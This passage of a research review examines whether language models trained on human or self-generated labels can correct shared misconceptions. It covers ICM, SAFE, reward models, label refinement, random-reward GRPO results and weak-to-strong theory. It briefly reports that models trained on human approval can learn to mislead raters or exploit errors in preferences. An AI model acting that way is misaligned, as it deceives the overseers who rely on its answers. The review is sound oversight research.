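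*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what a test of shared misconceptions needs. Its 85 questions are about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. Niwa and colleagues split eleven language models' answers to these questions into 1,913 separate claims. Three professional annotators checked every claim against government sites, newspapers and other sources from a list drawn up in advance. They judged each claim as of a stated date, because the answers to 46% of the questions can change over time. When two more annotators relabelled 50 of the claims, all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them.

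Labeling this carefully cost about $7.50 per claim. Using the labels, the team found that all six language models it tested were worse at checking claims that directly answered the question than at checking side details. An average over all the claims would hide this difference. Although the labels don't depend on popular opinion, they don't record how many people believed the misleading information.

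For some questions, one person knows the answer. For example, a blogger's profile can show whether a man or a woman wrote a post, regardless of what the raters think. Wen and colleagues used labels of this kind in their strongest comparison with people.

### Training a model on its own labels

Wen and colleagues wanted to find out how well a pretrained model could do with no human labels at all, an approach called unsupervised elicitation. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), has the model label a set of examples and then trains it on those labels. It relies on the idea that if the labels follow a concept the model already understands, such as truth, each label should be easy to predict from the others. The method searches for the set of labels with the highest score

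U = α · Σ log P(label i | example i, all the other labels) − number of contradictions,

where P is the probability the pretrained model gives to a label and α sets how much predictability counts. The search works as follows:

1. Give a few examples, usually eight, random labels.
2. Pick another example and find the label the model considers most likely, given all the labels so far.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, compare the consistent ways of labelling the two examples and keep the one with the highest score. In TruthfulQA, for example, two different answers to the same question can't both be true.
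4. Keep the change if it raises the total score. If it lowers the score, keep it only occasionally, and less and less often as the search goes on. This helps the search escape from a bad start.
5. Repeat, returning to earlier examples as well as new ones, and then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

Suppose the model has to label "the capital of Australia is Canberra" and "the capital of Turkey is Ankara". If it learned both facts in pretraining, marking one true makes it more likely to mark the other true. The method's formula has no term for truth, so it can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. It did no better than guessing when the researchers secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun.

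The team used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model for GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter model for the other tasks. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and the model had to judge whether a worked solution was correct.

| Task | Source of gold labels | Before training | Trained with ICM | Trained on gold labels | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Benchmark's reference answers | 60% | 90.9% | 92.0% | None |
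| GSM8K | Answer key, and a language model's check of the working | 48% | 77.0% | 78.1% | None |
| Alpaca | Majority of four people | 50% | 68.0% | – | 65.5% (model trained on human labels) |
| Author's gender | Authors' own reports | – | 79.7% | 80.5% | 60% (people themselves) |

On TruthfulQA and GSM8K, labels from the model itself worked almost as well as gold labels, but neither task had a human baseline. The 90.9% on TruthfulQA therefore doesn't show that the model knows more than a group of raters. Part of that score may also come from the style of the benchmark's answers, which helps reveal which ones are true. The paper's abstract could give the impression that ICM beat human labels on all of the first three tasks, but only Alpaca had human labels.

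On Alpaca, the model trained with ICM beat the model trained on human labels by 2.5 points. Each human training label came from one person, while the gold labels came from four. A model could beat single raters on this test just by better predicting what most people prefer, even when most people are wrong.

The gender task is the only one with both independent gold labels and a direct measurement of human accuracy. Wen and colleagues took pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be the man's. Five people recruited online judged 100 test pairs and were right 60% of the time. The model trained with ICM scored 80%, about the same as one trained on gold labels. With 100 pairs, the 60% has a standard error of about five points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

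This is good evidence that a model can be much better than people at a task without learning it from correct labels. It is weaker evidence that a model can exceed its raters, because the ICM model was never given their labels. Wen and colleagues separately prompted a model with 48 pairs that people had labelled, but those labels were only 53.8% accurate, and the model did worse than with ICM.

The overall figures also don't show how the model did on pairs that most people got wrong. People who were 60% accurate might have been mostly guessing, or they might have shared stereotypes about how men and women write, which were right for some pairs and wrong for others. Five people labelled each pair, so researchers could score the model separately on the pairs that most labellers got wrong.

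Another experiment suggests why ICM works so well. Wen and colleagues trained models on labels that were as accurate as ICM's but had randomly placed errors, and the models learned less than they did from ICM's labels. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's remaining mistakes are probably ones the model already tends to make, and training on them would make the model more confident in them.

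### The first claim of a superhuman fact-checker

The people in the gender study were ordinary annotators, and critics had already objected to that kind of baseline in 2024. That year, Google DeepMind introduced SAFE, which splits a long answer into separate facts and checks each one with a language model and Google Search. Developers can use a fact-checker's verdicts as rewards when they train a policy. According to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, SAFE agreed with crowd workers on 72% of roughly 16,000 facts. The researchers re-checked a sample of 100 disagreements and found SAFE right in 76 of them.

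Where SAFE and the crowd workers agreed, they were either both right or both wrong, so those facts don't affect the difference in their accuracy. On the other 28% of facts, SAFE was right 76% of the time and the workers at most 24%, a gap of at least 52 points. SAFE was therefore more accurate overall by at least 0.28 × 52, or about 15 points.

The sample doesn't show how accurate SAFE or the crowd workers were on the 72% of cases where they agreed. If a false belief is common both among crowd workers and on the web pages that SAFE finds, the two will agree on it and nobody will re-check it. The test can therefore show that SAFE corrected many of the workers' mistakes, but not that it avoided the misconceptions they share with those web pages.

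Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, objected that "superhuman" here might mean only "better than an underpaid crowd worker". Later results support him. Huang and colleagues ran SAFE with a newer language model on their research claims, and it scored 55.9%. Their figures imply that labelling every claim as supported would have scored about 59%. SAFE relied on short extracts from search results, and often rejected true claims because it hadn't found the evidence. Their own fact-checker, which reads whole documents and generates follow-up questions, scored 83.4% with the same language model. SAFE did beat crowd workers on simple facts, but that result poorly predicted its performance on harder ones.

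### When a better reward model makes a better policy

Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models that do well on RewardBench 2 also lead to better answers. In the first test, a policy wrote 16 answers to each question and each reward model chose one, a method called best-of-N sampling. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of the chosen answers. Of the benchmark's six parts, factuality was the best predictor.

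The benchmark was much less informative about policy quality when the researchers used 17 reward models to train policies by reinforcement learning. Very poor reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from about 50 to 68 all produced policies of roughly the same quality. This held when the reward model came from the same model family as the policy and had been trained on similar prompts. Policies did much worse when the reward model came from a different starting model, even if the reward model's benchmark score was high.

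Training on human approval can raise approval without raising accuracy. Wen and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned to mislead their raters this way.

Wen and colleagues also used their own method, ICM, to label 5,000 pairs of replies with the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, and trained a reward model on the labels. For comparison, they trained another reward model on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses for its products. They then trained an assistant with each reward model, using the same reinforcement learning on tasks that included mathematics, code and following instructions.

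The two assistants did equally well on average. The one trained without human labels was better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were especially good for the last two, where answers are clearly right or wrong.

They also tested the reward models themselves on the original RewardBench. With Claude 4 Sonnet and 5,000 pairs, the human labels produced the more accurate reward model on average. On two hard sets, one of chat questions and one of mathematics, most of the reward models did little better than guessing, while the one trained on human labels reached 66%. A strong model can apparently still learn something from good human labels that it doesn't learn from its own.

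However, this experiment doesn't show whether either assistant is more accurate than the people who labelled the data. The researchers had no gold labels for the assistants' answers, so they scored them with a third reward model, a production version based on Claude 4 Opus. If this model rewarded confident false answers, an assistant that gave them would score higher. Its scores may also agree more with those of a reward model trained on Claude's labels than with those of one trained on people's labels. The result shows that developers might be able to replace many human labels with a model's own and get an assistant that another reward model scores about as highly.

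### Correcting the training data

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, tested the usual two-stage training recipe with raters who made errors both in their sample answers and in their later choices between pairs of the model's answers. In most of the experiments, small language models acted as the raters. This let the researchers check mathematics answers against answer keys and test the models' programs by running them.

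After the first stage, the strong model was already more accurate than the small model whose answers it had imitated, as in other weak-to-strong studies. The second stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. This stage produced little or no further improvement and sometimes made the model worse. DPO improved the model when the researchers replaced the unreliable choices with correct ones, so the unreliable choices were a large part of the problem.

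Ye and colleagues explain this with the penalty β, which keeps a policy close to where it started. A weak penalty lets the policy learn to exploit mistakes in the choices, while a strong one keeps it from moving far enough to unlearn the mistakes it picked up from the sample answers. When the choices were unreliable, only a narrow range of penalties gave any improvement.

Their alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the raters' choices to repair the sample answers instead of adjusting the model directly. The researchers split the sample answers into two halves and train a separate model on each. Each model then answers the questions in the other half, so it can't repeat answers it memorised. A rater compares each new answer with the old one, and the new answer replaces the old if the rater prefers it. After changing at most 15% of the answers, the researchers train a fresh model on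 the repaired data and start another round.

In all four experiments with small models as raters, this worked better than DPO. The raters' choices mattered even though they were unreliable. When the researchers replaced old answers with new ones without asking a rater, performance fell.

Ye and colleagues then repeated the comparison with people. Online workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 sample answers, and 30 seconds to a minute for each comparison. Label refinement again did better than DPO over two rounds. In more than 20% of comparisons, workers preferred the model's new answer to the human one with at least moderate confidence. For example, one worker who was asked to explain a "random forest" had described an unmapped natural forest, and another worker replaced this with the model's correct explanation of the machine-learning method.

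The study with people didn't use gold labels. GPT-4o judged how often the final model's answers were better than reference answers, so the result reflects general quality rather than factual accuracy. The workers' mistakes also came more from hurrying under the time limit than from false beliefs. Their comparisons seem to have been fairly reliable, since the results were most like those of the earlier experiments with poor sample answers but correct choices. Ye and colleagues tested only DPO, and reinforcement learning with a separate reward model might behave differently.

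The random forest example worked because someone could recognise the right answer. To see what might happen with a shared misconception, suppose 100 people write an answer to the question about Australia's capital, and 60 write Sydney. Different people then compare each answer with a new one from the model, and whenever the two differ, 60% of people choose Sydney. This example leaves out the limit on how many answers can change.

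If the model writes Canberra nine times in ten, 54 of the 60 wrong answers will be paired with a right one. Raters will correct about 22 of them and change two or three right answers to wrong ones. The number of right answers rises from 40 to about 59, although most raters still believe the capital is Sydney. But if the model has learned to write Canberra only four times in ten, raters will correct about 10 answers and make about 14 right answers wrong, so the total falls to about 35. In this example, the data improve only if the model gives the right answer more than half the time. The method could correct a shared misconception, but only if the model still tends to give the right answer after training on data in which most of the answers are wrong.

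### Improvement from random rewards

Experiments with deliberately useless rewards show that a policy can become more accurate after training even when the labels are not the cause.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm called GRPO to train models to solve mathematics problems. For each problem, the model writes several solutions, and the algorithm makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Normally a program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Shao and colleagues also tried rewards that should have taught the model nothing about mathematics, or something false. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a standard test on which the model scored 49.4% before training.

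| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Nothing (each reward decided at random) | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in a box | 13.8 |

The wrong answers in the third row were plausible. The researchers selected problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded the model for giving that answer. They then tested it on other problems.

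Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so most of this model's improvement must have come from something it could already do. This suggests a further split of the gain over the zero-shot baseline:

trained − zero-shot = (trained on random rewards − zero-shot) + (trained − trained on random rewards).

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 29.1 points when trained with correct rewards and 21.4 when trained with random rewards, so only 7.7 points depended on the rewards being correct. A researcher who compared the final model only with its zero-shot baseline would have attributed all 29.1 points to the answer key.

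The split looks very different for other models and tests. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, or made them worse. They also did little for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's developers had collected its training data. On that test, rewards not based on the correct answer changed the model's score by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and rewarding correct answers worked clearly better.

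Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote its reasoning as computer programs, although it couldn't run them. These solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions written as programs from 65% to more than 90%. This shift can explain only part of the gain in accuracy. If accuracy within each group had stayed the same, writing every solution as a program would have raised the model's score by 11.5 points, from 49.4% to 60.9%. The remaining 10 points or so must have come from higher accuracy within the groups.

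Researchers disagree about why random rewards would have this effect. In the revised version of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues point to a rule in GRPO that limits how much a single update can change the probability of a word. With a limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%, while a word at 90% can rise freely because a 20% increase would take it past 100%. Over many updates, the rule may therefore favour whatever the model already tends to do. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that random rewards under this rule mainly change how varied the model's outputs are and give it no useful signal.

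Others suspect that the model had seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the same Qwen model improved steadily on newly generated arithmetic problems only with correct rewards. Random or wrong rewards produced small, unstable gains at best, and rewards that reversed right and wrong quickly ruined its performance.

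Memorised tests can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also saw large gains from random rewards on newly generated problems. They took two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, after some training on more carefully chosen data. They trained both on the same solutions with identical random rewards. When the later version had written the solutions, it gained an average of 13.7 points and the earlier one gained 2.9. This difference must come from what the models had already learned.

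These gains varied widely from run to run. With solutions written by the earlier version, the later version gained only 4.5 points on average over 16 runs, but in the best run it rose from 13.5% to 80%. Identifying that run requires gold labels, so random rewards are useful for studying a model but impractical for training one. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) also reports that random rewards did worse than three methods that reward a model for being confident or for giving consistent answers.

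Some of the reported gains may also reflect a low starting score. In a critique of several reinforcement learning papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the same model given a good prompt and some examples. But this comparison can't replace a control with random rewards. In tests by Mao and colleagues, two versions of OLMo both scored 3.5% before training, but their best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5% and 55%.

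Experiments on human raters could include a similar control. Researchers would train one copy of a policy on the raters' labels and another on the same labels shuffled between questions, then score both against gold labels. Any improvement the two share can't come from what the raters knew. Researchers would need to run each several times, given how much Mao and colleagues' results varied.

### Wrong answers the model would give anyway

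Reward errors do less damage when they are scattered. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) replaced correct answers to mathematics problems with wrong ones, mostly by adding or subtracting a small number or changing the sign. Training still worked well when 60% of the answers were wrong. With 90% wrong, it worked less well than training on a single problem with the right answer.

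A likely reason is that the model rarely produced the altered answers. If the right answer is 12 and the label is 17, all the model's solutions may earn 0. GRPO compares solutions with one another, so when they all earn the same reward, the problem has no effect on training.

A popular false answer is different because the model is likely to write it. If the label is Sydney and the model writes Sydney in four of ten attempts, training rewards those four and makes that answer more likely. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) shows how this kind of reinforcement can lower accuracy. The researchers rewarded a model for agreeing with its own most common answer. Its accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply as the common answers became less and less accurate and training kept reinforcing them. Performance stayed stable when the researchers left out the problems on which the common answer was wrong.

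This doesn't conflict with the 24.1 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained from rewards for plausible wrong answers, because Shao and colleagues measured that gain on other problems, where a better way of working could help. The gain doesn't show that the model avoided the particular errors it was rewarded for making. This distinction matters even more for factual questions, because a better way of working can't supply a fact the model never learned.

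## What a model learns when the errors in its labels follow a pattern

Real labels contain both random errors and errors that follow a pattern, so researchers who want to compare their effects have to make the labels themselves. They can start from gold labels and corrupt the same number of them for each of two student models, at random for one and according to a rule for the other. Any difference between the students then comes from the rule.

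### Equal accuracy, different errors

Burns and colleagues ran a simple version of this test on SciQ, the science questions from their weak-to-strong work. They passed the questions through a mid-sized model and recorded its internal activations, a long list of numbers for each question. The supervisor was a linear classifier that received only the first part of each list. The students were linear classifiers that received that part and more, so they could use any rule the supervisor could. The supervisor learned from gold labels for 10,000 questions and then labelled another 13,000 for the students.

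The students were hardly more accurate than their supervisor, and they agreed with it much more often than it was right. The researchers then replaced the supervisor's labels with gold labels, flipping enough of them at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. Students trained on these labels were far more accurate than the labels were, because nothing about a question predicts a random flip.

In a third test, the team took a supervisor that the students could copy perfectly and flipped some of its labels at random. The students recovered roughly the supervisor's original accuracy. If a supervisor is right 80% of the time and a fifth of its labels are flipped, the labels are right 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. A student that returns to 80% is 12 points more accurate than its labels, but it hasn't corrected any of the supervisor's own mistakes. A model that learns majority opinion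 is more accurate than the average rater in the same way.

The team also fine-tuned whole language models on several datasets. For each dataset they made several sets of labels, all with the same share of errors as a small model's labels:

- the small model's own labels;
- gold labels with errors on random questions;
- errors on the longest questions;
- errors on the shortest questions;
- errors on the questions that the strong model, trained on gold labels, was least sure about;
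- errors on the questions that the same model answered correctly with the most confidence.

PGR varied widely between these sets, although all were equally accurate. With the small model's own labels, students often improved at first and then started to learn its errors. When the errors fell on the longest questions, students learned them much sooner. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training and didn't learn the errors.

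None of these sets is a good substitute for human misconceptions. The last one most resembles labels from raters who deny a fact the model has learned, but people don't usually go wrong on exactly the questions that are easiest for a model. Burns and colleagues warn that random noise is especially unlike human error, so good results with it are easy to get and not very informative.

Students can start learning their supervisors' errors early in training. On the comparisons used for ChatGPT's reward models, students much larger than their supervisors often became more accurate and then less accurate well before they had seen all the data once. Making only one pass over the data, as developers of reward models usually do, therefore doesn't reliably prevent the problem. Adding random noise to the labels made students worse at copying their supervisors, especially early in training, but they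 ended up no more accurate.

### Putting the supervisor's answer in the prompt

To make copying as easy as possible, Burns and colleagues stated the supervisor's label, "correct" or "incorrect", in every question and asked the student for its own answer. The student could then fit the training labels perfectly by repeating the label in the prompt, without any knowledge of the subject. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, which rewards a student for being confident in its own answers, average PGR fell from around 0.8 to 0.046, although the loss still helped on several tasks.

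This result is compatible with the team's finding that larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. To copy an error, a student has to predict when the supervisor will make it. A small model's errors depend on quirks of its own training, and a large model's training would teach it little about those quirks. The large model can also produce more of the right answers, so correct labels are easier for it to fit. When the prompt contains the supervisor's opinion, the student can copy that opinion without having to predict the supervisor's errors.

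Burns and colleagues point to similar findings in research on knowledge distillation, where networks trained to reproduce another network's outputs are surprisingly bad at it, even when they are large enough to do it. They expect this protection against copying the supervisor's errors to disappear with unlimited data, because plain training would then produce a perfect imitation of the supervisor. How closely a student imitates its supervisor therefore depends on its size, how much data it has, and how easily it can predict the errors.

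### The errors a student can't represent

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a theorem that makes part of this precise. It covers questions with numerical answers and measures error as the average squared difference from the truth. The misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student's answers and the supervisor's labels. Under three conditions,

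student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

The student therefore improves on its supervisor by at least as much as it fails to fit the supervisor's labels. The conditions are:

- The student can represent the truth exactly.
- Training finds the best fit to the labels among all the functions the student can represent.
- Those functions form a convex set, which means that a weighted average of any two of them is also in the set. This holds when researchers train only the last linear layer of a network.

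In the geometric proof, the labels are a point outside the convex set, and the truth is a point in it. Training moves the student to the point in the set closest to the labels. The lines from the student to the labels and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the labels to the truth is therefore at least the sum of the squared distances from the student to each.

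Suppose raters guess the year in which films came out. Their guesses are two years too late for comedies and two years too early for dramas, plus one year too late for films with long titles and one year too early for films with short ones. If the two errors add up and the four kinds of film are equally common, the guesses are off by +3, +1, −1 and −3 years, and the average squared error is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5, which is 2² + 1². Suppose also that genre and title length are unrelated to each other, to the true year and to everything else that a student model trained on these guesses can use. If the student can represent the true years, it learns the errors it can represent and not the rest.

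| What the student can represent, besides the truth | Error it inherits | Error it drops |
|---|---|---|
| Neither genre nor title length | 0 | 5 |
| Title length only | 1 | 4 |
| Genre only | 4 | 1 |
| Both | 5 | 0 |

In this example, the misfit, the error the student drops, and the student's gain over the raters are all equal. The raters' accuracy is the same in all four rows, so it can't determine how good the student will be.

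Li and Cai extend the calculation to students that can't represent the whole truth. In their example of supervisors with an error of 5, a student trained on correct labels would still have an error of 2. The student's total error is therefore 3 if it inherits an error of 1 from the supervisors, and 6 if it inherits an error of 4. In the second case, the student avoids 1 of the supervisors' 5 but adds 2 of its own, so it ends up worse than they are.

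They also built a set of simulated supervisors and measured the rank correlation between the supervisors' accuracy and their value to the student. The correlation was only 0.34 when the supervisors' errors were structured, compared with 0.70 when the errors had no particular direction.

The theorem explains the first SciQ test well. The students could represent every rule that the supervisor could use, so they could fit its labels almost perfectly, and both the misfit and the gain were small. The theorem doesn't apply exactly, because the classifiers in that test minimised a different kind of error than the theorem assumes.

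A smaller squared error doesn't always mean more right answers. Suppose again that 60 of 100 raters say the capital of Australia is Sydney. Record each answer as 1 for Sydney and 0 for Canberra, so the correct value is 0 and the raters' average squared error is 0.6. A student that can't tell the raters apart will learn the average answer, 0.6. Its squared error is 0.36 and its misfit is 0.24, so it has improved on the raters by the misfit. But 0.6 means that Sydney is the more likely answer, so the student will choose Sydney every time and always be wrong, while the raters were right 40% of the time.

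### Estimating the gain without gold labels

In Charikar and colleagues' experiments on synthetic and real data, the student's gain was very close to its misfit. This is useful because measuring misfit doesn't require gold labels. Charikar and colleagues suggest that developers with several possible supervisors should choose the one with the smallest difference between its error and the student's misfit, although measuring the supervisor's error does require gold labels.

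The estimate works only if the student can represent the truth. If it can't, what it drops from the labels may be correct. Li and Cai's two situations have the same misfit and look identical without gold labels. In one, the student drops something its supervisor had right, and its squared error is 4.25, compared with the supervisor's 3.25. In the other, it drops a mistake, and its error is 8.25, compared with the supervisor's 11.25. A language model that never learned a fact could similarly fail to fit a rater's correct label, and this would look the same as rejecting a wrong one.

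When developers train all the weights of a large language model, it can fit almost any pattern, given enough data and training. If what a student "can represent" is taken that literally, the theorem would not guarantee any gain. Language models do beat their supervisors, probably because they have too few labels or too little training to learn all the errors. In practice, how quickly they learn an error matters more than whether they can represent it. This fits the tests with spoiled labels, in which students learned errors on long questions early and did not learn random errors at all.

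### An error that every rater makes

Comparing raters' answers can reveal some of their mistakes, but not the ones they all share. Suppose three raters date a film to 1994, 1996 and 1998. Their answers differ by the same amounts whether the film came out in 1996 or 1986. If it came out in 1996, their errors are −2, 0 and +2 years. If it came out in 1986, each error is ten years greater, at +8, +10 and +12. Li and Cai prove the general result that adding the same error to every supervisor and changing the truth to match changes nothing a researcher can observe without gold labels. This holds however much unlabelled data the researcher has and however many students they train.

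Statistical methods that estimate raters' reliability from how often they agree typically assume that, once the true answer is fixed, one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. This assumption fails when many raters share a misconception, and those who repeat it look reliable because they agree with each other.

Adding raters can also improve the labels without improving the student. Suppose two raters both guess release years one year too late for films with long titles and one year too early for films with short ones. One rater also adds a year for comedies and subtracts a year for dramas, and the other does the opposite. Each has an average squared error of 2. Averaging their guesses cancels the genre errors and reduces the error to 1. But a student that can represent title length but not genre drops the genre errors anyway, so its error is 1 whether it learns from one rater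 or both. Voting and training both remove scattered mistakes, so their benefits partly overlap.

Developers can use gold labels to detect the shared error, and may need fewer of them than the student's size suggests. Li and Cai consider a developer who trains a student on a weighted mixture of labels from m supervisors and uses gold labels to choose the weights. The developer has to estimate at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however complex the student is. The expected loss from imperfect weights is at most proportional to (m − 1)/n, where n is the number of gold labels. With the same supervisors, going from 100 gold labels to 400 would cut this limit to a quarter.

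Their simulations also tested how many gold labels it takes to tell whether a student will beat its supervisors. When the student dropped the same thing from every supervisor's labels, 100 to 110 gold labels were enough to judge this correctly for all the supervisors nine times in ten, with anywhere from 2 to 256 supervisors. When it dropped unrelated things, the number needed rose from 175 with 2 supervisors to 749 with 256.

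Those figures depend on the gold labels covering the relevant questions. Li and Cai show that random sampling can miss rare kinds of question. If a type of misconception makes up 1% of questions, a random sample of 100 has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no example of it. With 300 questions, the chance is about 5%. A developer who suspects a particular misconception would do better to test for it directly than to spend the same budget on random questions. These results are for squared error and students that learn linearly, and all the experiments use synthetic data, so the numbers won't apply directly to language models.

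### Changing the mix of questions

Many errors come from following a rule that usually works. A model that learns to recognise cows in photographs of farms may rely partly on the grass, and then fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Researchers call the link between grass and cows a spurious correlation. Naming a country's best-known city as its capital is a similar rule.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied supervisors that had learned rules like these. They call the examples where the rule fails the minority group. In their analysis, the student's gain over its supervisor depends on the minority group's share of the data the supervisor learned from and its share of the data the supervisor then labels for the student. If the two shares are equal, a student with enough labels always beats its supervisor in their model.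 The gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference between the shares, and it can become a loss. With shares of 40% for the supervisor and 10% for the student, the student can do worse than its supervisor however many labels it gets, if the minority group differs enough from the rest of the examples.

The researchers tested this on four sets of images. One, Waterbirds, mostly shows water birds against water and land birds against land, and only 5% of its training pictures break the pattern. The researchers used pairs of pretrained vision models and trained only the final layer of each. When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, the student gained more if its own data included more minority examples. When the supervisor had learned from the original, biased data, the student gained on all four sets if its own data had the same bias, but it gained less as the researchers made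 its data more balanced.

The second finding may seem surprising, since balanced data usually make a model less biased. A likely reason is that a supervisor that relies on the background mislabels birds on the "wrong" background more often, and balanced data contain more of those birds. Something similar could happen with factual questions. A developer worried about misconceptions might add many questions like the one about Australia to the training set. If the same raters labelled them, most of the new labels would be wrong. The extra questions would help only if their labels came from better-informed raters or another reliable source.

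Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy that doesn't require knowing which examples belong to the minority group. After the usual training, they select the examples on which the student is most confident and train it again on those alone. They also replace the usual penalty for disagreeing with a label, −log p, with

(1 − p^q) / q,

where p is the probability the student gives to the supervisor's label and q is a number between 0 and 1. As p approaches zero, the usual penalty grows without limit, but this one never exceeds 1/q. The student therefore comes under less pressure to accept a label it is sure is wrong.

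The remedy improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, with a mean relative gain of 4% to 12% depending on the dataset. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the group where the model was least accurate rose by a relative 21%. Both parts of the remedy helped. When the supervisor was biased and the student's data were balanced, selecting confident examples mattered more than changing the penalty, apparently because it removed many of the minority examples. This suggests that the remedy works partly by leaving out the examples with the worst labels.

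That could help with facts too. If training on the raters' labels left the model unsure about Australia's capital, the second round would drop the question, and the model might go back to the answer it learned in pretraining. But if the model were confident that the capital is Sydney, the second round would keep the question and reinforce the error. Liu and colleagues tested only images, so their results aren't direct evidence either way.

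### Patterns that come from the model

A model trained without human labels can still learn the wrong pattern. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods that try to get true answers from a pretrained model without labels for the task. One of the prompting methods has the model label examples, puts those labels in the prompt, and repeats the process. Earlier work found that this method takes much less compute than internal coherence maximisation, the method behind the results on TruthfulQA and blog posts, and that its labels are about as accurate.

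Other methods use a probe, which reads the answer from the model's activations. Contrast-consistent search, for example, pairs each statement with "yes" and then with "no", and looks for a direction in the activations that gives the two versions confident and opposite scores. A direction that tracks truth should do this, but so can one that tracks any other yes-or-no property the model represents.

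The first test used school mathematics problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. The researchers picked one solution at random and added a line to the prompt in which a character agreed with it, so the character's opinion was no guide to the right answer. Adding this line lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 points. Adding punctuation to one of the solutions changed most methods' accuracy by no more than 5 points, and changing the tense by no more than 2. The researchers suggest that agreement is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense, which makes these methods more likely to find agreement instead of truth.

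The second test used LIAR, a collection of statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement has one label for accuracy and another, uncorrelated with the first, for political leaning. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched leaning better than accuracy. When it asked about accuracy, all but one type of method still gave answers that matched leaning better. The exception combined many probes, each using one of the main directions in which the activations varied.

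One method that failed was a probe trained on gold labels for an easier task, judging statements about which of two numbers is larger. The labels were correct, but they didn't help the probe separate truth from politics because none of the statements involved politics.

The character's opinion in the mathematics test resembles the supervisor's opinion in Burns and colleagues' earlier prompts. Training directly rewarded repeating the supervisor's opinion, because it always matched the training label. No label in the mathematics test rewarded agreement with the character, but many methods still picked up the character's opinion. This suggests that language models represent what a person in the text believes clearly enough for methods that search for truth to find that belief by mistake.

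On these two datasets, Canavan and colleagues tested only Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, and had it answer without reasoning first. They didn't test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, but they note that weak-to-strong methods use confidence losses similar to some of the techniques they studied. A loss that reinforces a student model's existing predictions could therefore have the same weakness when those predictions follow politics or popularity. They also warn that such failures can go unnoticed in practice, because developers use these methods when they have no gold labels.

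### Are popular false beliefs easy to learn?

A limited search of papers from 2025 onwards found no experiment that trained a reward model on human labels after measuring the misconceptions the raters shared. The experiments above used corrupted labels, small models' errors, image backgrounds and a character's opinion. They therefore give only indirect evidence about whether popular false beliefs are easy for a language model to copy.

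Burns and colleagues warn that people's errors may be much easier for a language model to predict than a small model's errors, and there is good reason to think so. A model can probably learn "what most people would say" as a single idea that predicts raters' answers on many subjects. Existing models already switch easily to a mistaken speaker's point of view, as GPT-3 did when Lin and colleagues gave it a conspiracy theorist's sample answers.

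Even a small share of misconceptions gives a model a reason to learn the popular answer, if it has enough labels. Suppose that on every question a rater has a 0.7 probability of giving the popular answer over its one alternative, and that the popular answer is false on 5% of questions. A rule that always predicts the popular answer will match 70% of the labels. A rule that always predicts the truth will match 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 68%. The average evidence in each label for the first rule over the second is

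H(0.68) − H(0.70) ≈ 0.016, where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

An ideal learner that starts with no preference between the two rules would typically favour the popular answer by e^1.6, or about 5 to 1, after 100 labels and by around nine million to one after 1,000. If only 1% of questions were misconceptions, 1,000 labels would still give odds of nearly 30 to 1. Developers often train reward models on tens of thousands of comparisons or more, so a low share of misconceptions does little to stop a learner that considers both rules from favouring the popular answer.

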